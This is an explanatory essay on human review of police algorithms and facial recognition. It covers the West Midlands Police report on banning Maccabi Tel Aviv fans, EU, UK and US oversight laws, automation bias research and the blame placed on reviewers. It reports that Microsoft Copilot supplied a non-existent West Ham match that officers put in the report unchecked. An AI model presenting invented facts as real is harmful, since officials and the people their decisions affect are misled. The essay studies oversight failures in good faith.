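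A police report for the group's meeting on October 24 stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, writes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone he interviewed traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, adds that the use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised.

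Several people could have caught the mistake by checking a list of past fixtures, but neither the commander who wrote the report nor the senior officers who approved it did so. The force had an intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the material bypassed it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group had asked for "robust" information but failed to challenge what it received. Each could assume that someone earlier had checked the information, just as the officers who stopped Denise Green in San Francisco could assume that someone had checked her number plate.

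The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group decided on October 16, eight days before it met to consider the written report. But the group's chair had promised that the October 24 meeting would be "a wholly fresh consideration" based on the report, and the ban stayed in place. The committee also saw evidence that Copilot had supplied some of the force's claims about Amsterdam, a few of which were already in a letter to the group on October 10. Those claims mattered more than the West Ham match, because it was events in Amsterdam that had turned the force against admitting the fans.

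People made many of the errors without using AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot. For example, the report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, but the only recorded case was of a Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal.

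Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. Nearly all the errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. Selective adherence, in which officers accept a chatbot's claims when these fit what they already believe, would have a similar result. Better software might have prevented the error about the West Ham match, but it would not have corrected the commanders' view of Amsterdam.

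The force's leaders then gave Parliament wrong information about where the match had come from. On December 1 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On January 6 he said that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. Others in the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by then, but nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence in a letter six days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "lack of professional curiosity". The JC reports that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before the report.

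On January 14 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, the chief of West Midlands Police, according to UnHerd (2026). He stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. The force also suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*.

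In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether Guildford failed to scrutinise the report and whether the officer who led the work of compiling it failed to ensure its accuracy. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

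## Legal duties to keep a human decision, and whether they work

European law restricts automated police decisions mainly when no person takes part in them, and British law makes a similar distinction. Several American states forbid arrests based on a face match alone. A police force can therefore change its legal position by having an officer approve each output. This approval does not guarantee that the officer will catch errors, and the laws differ in how much they require of it.

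### The word "solely" in European law

Police in the European Union are subject to the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, a companion to the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise such decisions only if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

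This rule affects few of the tools that police use, because an officer is nearly always involved between the tool's output and an arrest. Green points out that such laws, read literally, don't apply if a human is even nominally involved. They may even encourage an agency to add a person who approves everything. To try to prevent this, European data protection authorities said in their guidance on the GDPR's similar rule that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

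Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned the use of AI systems to predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone) or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also does not cover maps of likely crime locations, because they make no prediction about an individual.

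HART, the Durham tool that forecast reoffending, would be hard to classify under this ban. It profiled suspects, using details such as their age, postcode and criminal record. But a force could argue that its predictions did not rest solely on profiling, because the custody officer's own assessment was part of them.

The Act also limits live facial recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Police may not rely solely on a live match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect.

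### What the AI Act requires of the reviewer

The AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police tools. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that these rules divide responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

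The Act explicitly gives only the company the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. But the known causes of the bias are split between the company, which controls the screen and the manual, and the police force, which controls the workload, the staffing and most of the training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a force should share the duty under Article 26. They also fear that companies will assume a printed warning is enough, a reading they reject because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Skitka's flying experiments support their concern, since teaching students about the bias reduced only one kind of error.

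A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong approval rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, because careful people also make mistakes. An expert witness would need a series of decisions, and could check their time stamps for signs of inattention. The Act names only automation bias, not the opposite habit of rejecting good advice. A company could therefore protect itself by designing a system that encourages reviewers to reject too much advice, which would harm the force and the people its decisions affect.

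Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where two checks are deemed disproportionate. These are the officials most likely to detain someone because of a match. *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and warns Britain not to copy them.

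The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two people checking the match separately. Suppose each would accept 30 of every 100 wrong matches. Both would accept only nine if their mistakes were unrelated, but all 30 if the second reviewer always agreed with the first. Even with separate reviews, the real figure would probably fall in between, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both people.

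The Act's original timetable made the high-risk duties binding from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing. Under the original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a British police decision counts as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement", a test that a token approval should fail. This part of the Act came fully into force on February 5, 2026, and applies to decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious adverse effect. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's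 approval, about which arrangements count.

The same Act made it easier for police to make decisions without human involvement. Previously, police could make a significant decision solely by automated means only if the law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Under the new Act, police still need either a law that requires or authorises such a decision or the person's explicit consent if they use sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone.

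A force may now leave other significant decisions to software if it informs the person, lets them make representations, gives them access to human intervention, and lets them contest the outcome. It can omit these safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In that case the software acts before a person reviews the decision, which is level 7 or higher on the ten-level automation scale.

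The ICO considers solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes rare in law enforcement, so the more pressing question is which of the existing approvals are meaningful. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's draft guidance, a reviewer must

- assess the output before the decision takes effect
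- be able to change the outcome
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some cases unexamined. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* covers the general data protection regime, not the police provisions, but the Act uses the same words in both.

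Organisations can easily misjudge how much their staff contribute to decisions. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support, although the regulator's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. The problem may be less common in policing, because it is harder to arrest someone without thinking than to reject a job application. But police forces also describe their tools as decision support, and that description is not evidence of what officers do.

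### The planned facial-recognition law

Britain still has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from December 4, 2025 to February 12, 2026, and the department promised to respond within 12 weeks. It published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on November 4, almost six months late. The response commits the government to a new statutory framework for biometric and similar technologies, with specific powers and obligations for their users and a single independent oversight body.

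The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The law would also allow facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present, and police technologies would need independent testing for bias. The listed safeguards do not include a duty for a person to confirm each match, though the planned code of practice could still contain one. The announcement mentions a human decision only in an endorsement from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing.

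The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan but lists questions the plan leaves open, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what "meaningful oversight" will mean in practice, and whether the new body will have enough resources. When the commissioner, William Webster, published the statement on November 17, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation of police technology that will also examine whether the technology delivers the promised benefits.

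### American limits on arrests after a face match

American states have approached the problem through the law of evidence. In the Osorio case, a federal judge relied on the Constitution to reject an arrest based only on a match. Some states had already set similar limits by statute.

Washington's 2020 law forbids police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires that high-impact decisions be "subject to meaningful human review" (quoted in Green), which it defines as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Maryland's 2024 law requires police to have additional, independently obtained evidence before they use a match to establish probable cause or a positive identification. Virginia's 2022 law forbids police to include a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, but allows a defendant to use one as evidence of innocence.

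"Sole basis" has the same weakness as "solely automated", because any additional evidence, however weak, may be enough to satisfy the rule. In Washington, a detective could cite a line-up held after the match. Maryland's word "independently" gives a defence lawyer a better argument against that line-up, since the witness may be responding to the same resemblance that the software found. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is clearer than either statute because it specifically bars arrests based on a match followed directly by a line-up.

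Virginia's rule prevents a judge from giving a match too much weight, but a detective might read it as a reason to leave the face search out of the application. The judge would then not know that the witness's line-up choice came after the search, and would have no reason to discount it.

### An officer who approves 200 alerts a shift

Suppose an officer in a control room reviews 200 live facial recognition alerts in an eight-hour shift, spends about five seconds on each and approves 199. After each approval, a patrol finds and arrests the person without further checks. The table applies the main rules to these approvals.

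| Rule | What a human decision requires | Do the approvals count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A decision not based solely on automated processing | Probably, by the letter, though not if a court treats them as a token gesture |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Separate confirmation by two competent people | No, unless EU or national law exempts the police |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Meaningful human involvement in the decision | Only for alerts that the officer really assessed |
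| Washington State law | Review by a trained person who can change the decision | Yes, if the officer has the training and authority, but an arrest still needs other evidence |

If the British officer examined 20 alerts properly and clicked through the other 180, those 180 would count as decisions without meaningful human involvement under the regulator's draft guidance. Since these decisions used biometric data, the force would need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises them. The force's position would be stronger if the patrol checked each person's identity before deciding on an arrest. The patrol would then make the meaningful decision, and the control room would have decided only whom to approach. A brief conversation is also less likely than an arrest to count as a significant decision.

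The officer's approval rate doesn't show whether the reviews were careful. In London, about one alert in 200 is now false, so a perfect reviewer would also approve about 199 of 200. The time stamps give more reason for suspicion, but an officer can judge some pairs of faces in a few seconds. A force could find out more by planting 20 false alerts over several weeks. An officer who rejects only two of them, rather than 18, is mostly passing on the software's decisions instead of making their own.

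Workload also limits how much scrutiny the force can expect. Spending two minutes on each of 200 alerts takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time for breaks or calling the patrols. If the force wants that much scrutiny, it has to pay for more reviewers or raise the match threshold to reduce the number of alerts.

### Green's case against human oversight duties

Green thinks stricter wording would not solve the problem. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the software, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

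Green finds little evidence that any of these improves decisions. People who can override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. People also give more weight to whatever factor the software emphasises, even when they don't follow its recommendation. Green sees a contradiction in asking staff to find the mistakes of a tool that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

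Green's second argument is that oversight duties can make matters worse by legitimising bad systems. His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and about fairness to defendants, and relied on judges' discretion to address both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and raises the court's own concerns if it does.

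Agencies can praise a tool's accuracy when they introduce it and point to the human reviewer when somebody criticises it. Austria's employment service described its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but also as only a "second opinion". London's police similarly cite officers' review of every alert as a safeguard.

Green's claim that people are unreliable reviewers has stronger evidence than his claim about legitimation. Many experiments support the first claim, although much of his evidence that overrides do harm comes from American judges who detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Some of those judges may have considered factors that the algorithm ignored, or put more weight on public safety than its designers did. The claim about legitimation rests on examples of officials using human review to defend a system, which do not show how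 many of those systems the officials would have abandoned without it.

Green wants to keep people involved rather than let the software decide. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision at all, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. For some tools, including police facial recognition, he favours a ban. He argues that better human review would not help with these tools, because a more accurate system could still expand surveillance or deepen injustice.

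### The evidence that police follow wrong advice

Green cites two sources, one about London and one about Detroit, for his claim that police follow incorrect advice from algorithms. The London source is a 2020 work by Fussey and Murray, who had observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. Green reports that officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. This fits the trials' numbers, since officers accepted 26 of 42 alerts and identity checks confirmed eight.

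The ratio slightly overstates what is known, because four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could check them. Still, most of the people officers stopped were the wrong person, which is strong evidence of misplaced trust in the software. Officers also rejected 16 alerts, so they did not always follow the software, but their review was unreliable. The trial involved a few dozen alerts from a system much less accurate than today's.

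Green attributes the Detroit arrest of Robert Williams "solely" to a face match, citing a 2020 news report by Kashmir Hill. The police also had a weak line-up identification. The software had ranked Williams ninth, so somebody must have chosen him over the eight candidates ranked as more similar. The detectives trusted a lead that began with software, but they were not simply following its top match. The case supports Green's wider point that a person's involvement did not prevent an error, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias.

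### The reply from Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer the best counterexample to Green, and he acknowledges it. They studied a child-welfare hotline where the screen labelled a case a mandatory investigation when the predicted risk of a child being removed from home reached 18 out of 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases with this label, compared with about 45 percent of all cases. A technical fault had put the label on some cases by mistake. Staff investigated 57 percent of those and overrode the label in the other 43 percent. Some of those investigations may also have been correct, because the caller could have reported something alarming that the score did not include.

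Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The results suggest that they chose well. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. For scores that were too high, the researchers saw a clear difference only in the highest range.

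That is a reason to be cautious about applying the study to policing. A score that is too high resembles a false alert, because both direct official attention at someone who may not warrant it, and staff caught this kind of error less consistently. Also, a "wrong" score in the study was one that differed from what the model should have produced, which could itself be a poor prediction. Many of the differences were small.

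The staff also had several advantages that De-Arteaga and colleagues think contributed to the result. The fault often made the software read a family's history as zero, but staff could look up the correct history in county records. They had the caller's account and time to consider it. They had also done the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to assess a case without a score. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Because the researchers analysed past decisions and ran no experiment, they can't say which advantage mattered most.

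People can correct software when they have other information about the case and the time and skill to use it. A detective with a week to investigate a face match can have all three, if the force insists on checks such as whether the suspect has an alibi. An operator who compares two photographs in a van has almost none of them, so the study and Green's police examples are compatible. A law that requires only a person's approval does not provide the information, time or skill.

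### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error is often the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, blaming the person nearest to the failure can protect the technology and the organisation that chose it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

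Green sees this pattern in Detroit. The police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the way police had carried out the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had introduced a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on black faces, in the American city with the largest share of black residents. Green also reports the chief's admission that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If so, the department's leaders knew that nearly every lead would need a check that could expose a mistake.

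The detective, however, is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because he could have asked Williams where he had been and chosen a witness who had seen the thief in person. Blaming only the leadership would ignore those choices. The control-room officer with 200 alerts is a better example. That officer's name is on every approval, but other people set the match threshold, compiled the watchlist and decided how many alerts one officer would review.

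Responsibility can also extend to senior officers. The watchdog's investigation of West Midlands Police covers the former chief constable as well as the staff member who used the AI searches.

### Records, published rates and joint tests

A police force can prepare for a fair inquiry by logging more than the officer's clicks, because clicks alone would provide evidence against only the officer. For each output, the log should record what the officer saw and for how long, what the officer decided and why, and what later turned out to be true. It should also record the threshold, the software version, the number of alerts during that shift, and who approved these arrangements.

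British data protection law offers mixed support for such records. Burges Salmon report that the regulator's draft guidance emphasises documenting how and when a person was involved. But the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) says police no longer have to log why staff consult or disclose personal information in automated systems. Forces that want to know why an officer accepted a match will have to record the reason deliberately.

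Publishing override rates would let outsiders see how often officers disagree with a tool, and Green suggests checking these rates for racial disparities. Forces should also publish error rates, specifically how many wrong outputs officers stopped and how many right ones they rejected, because excellent and careless reviewers can both have an override rate of 5 percent.

Green proposes testing how people use a tool before a police force adopts it. Developers would first test it with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The agency would adopt the tool only if it improved their decisions. In 2022, Green found no policy that required such a test. The British government now plans to test the technology for bias, but an algorithm can pass that test even if the officers who review its matches accept nearly all of them.

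Suppose a force tests its reviewers on 400 alerts, of which 40 are wrong. The reviewers reject 30 of the wrong alerts but also 36 of the 360 correct ones. This reduces mistaken stops from 40 to ten, but overall accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent because the reviewers reject more correct alerts than wrong ones. Whether they improve the system depends on how the force weighs a mistaken stop against a missed suspect, which it should decide before it sees the results.

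A test like this probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors. They know they are being tested, and one alert in ten is wrong, whereas on duty it may be one in 200. Planting errors in daily work would give a more realistic figure, but a force would need to plant many of them. Even if officers caught all of 40 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 7 percent of such errors in the long run.

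Small forces could not easily afford this work. A national body could run the first test for everyone, much as Britain now tests face-recognition algorithms centrally. Local checks would still be necessary because British forces use live facial recognition in different ways, as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has observed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before they use it. If a police department had to include the results of a joint test in such a report, councillors could see before voting how many wrong alerts its officers had let through.
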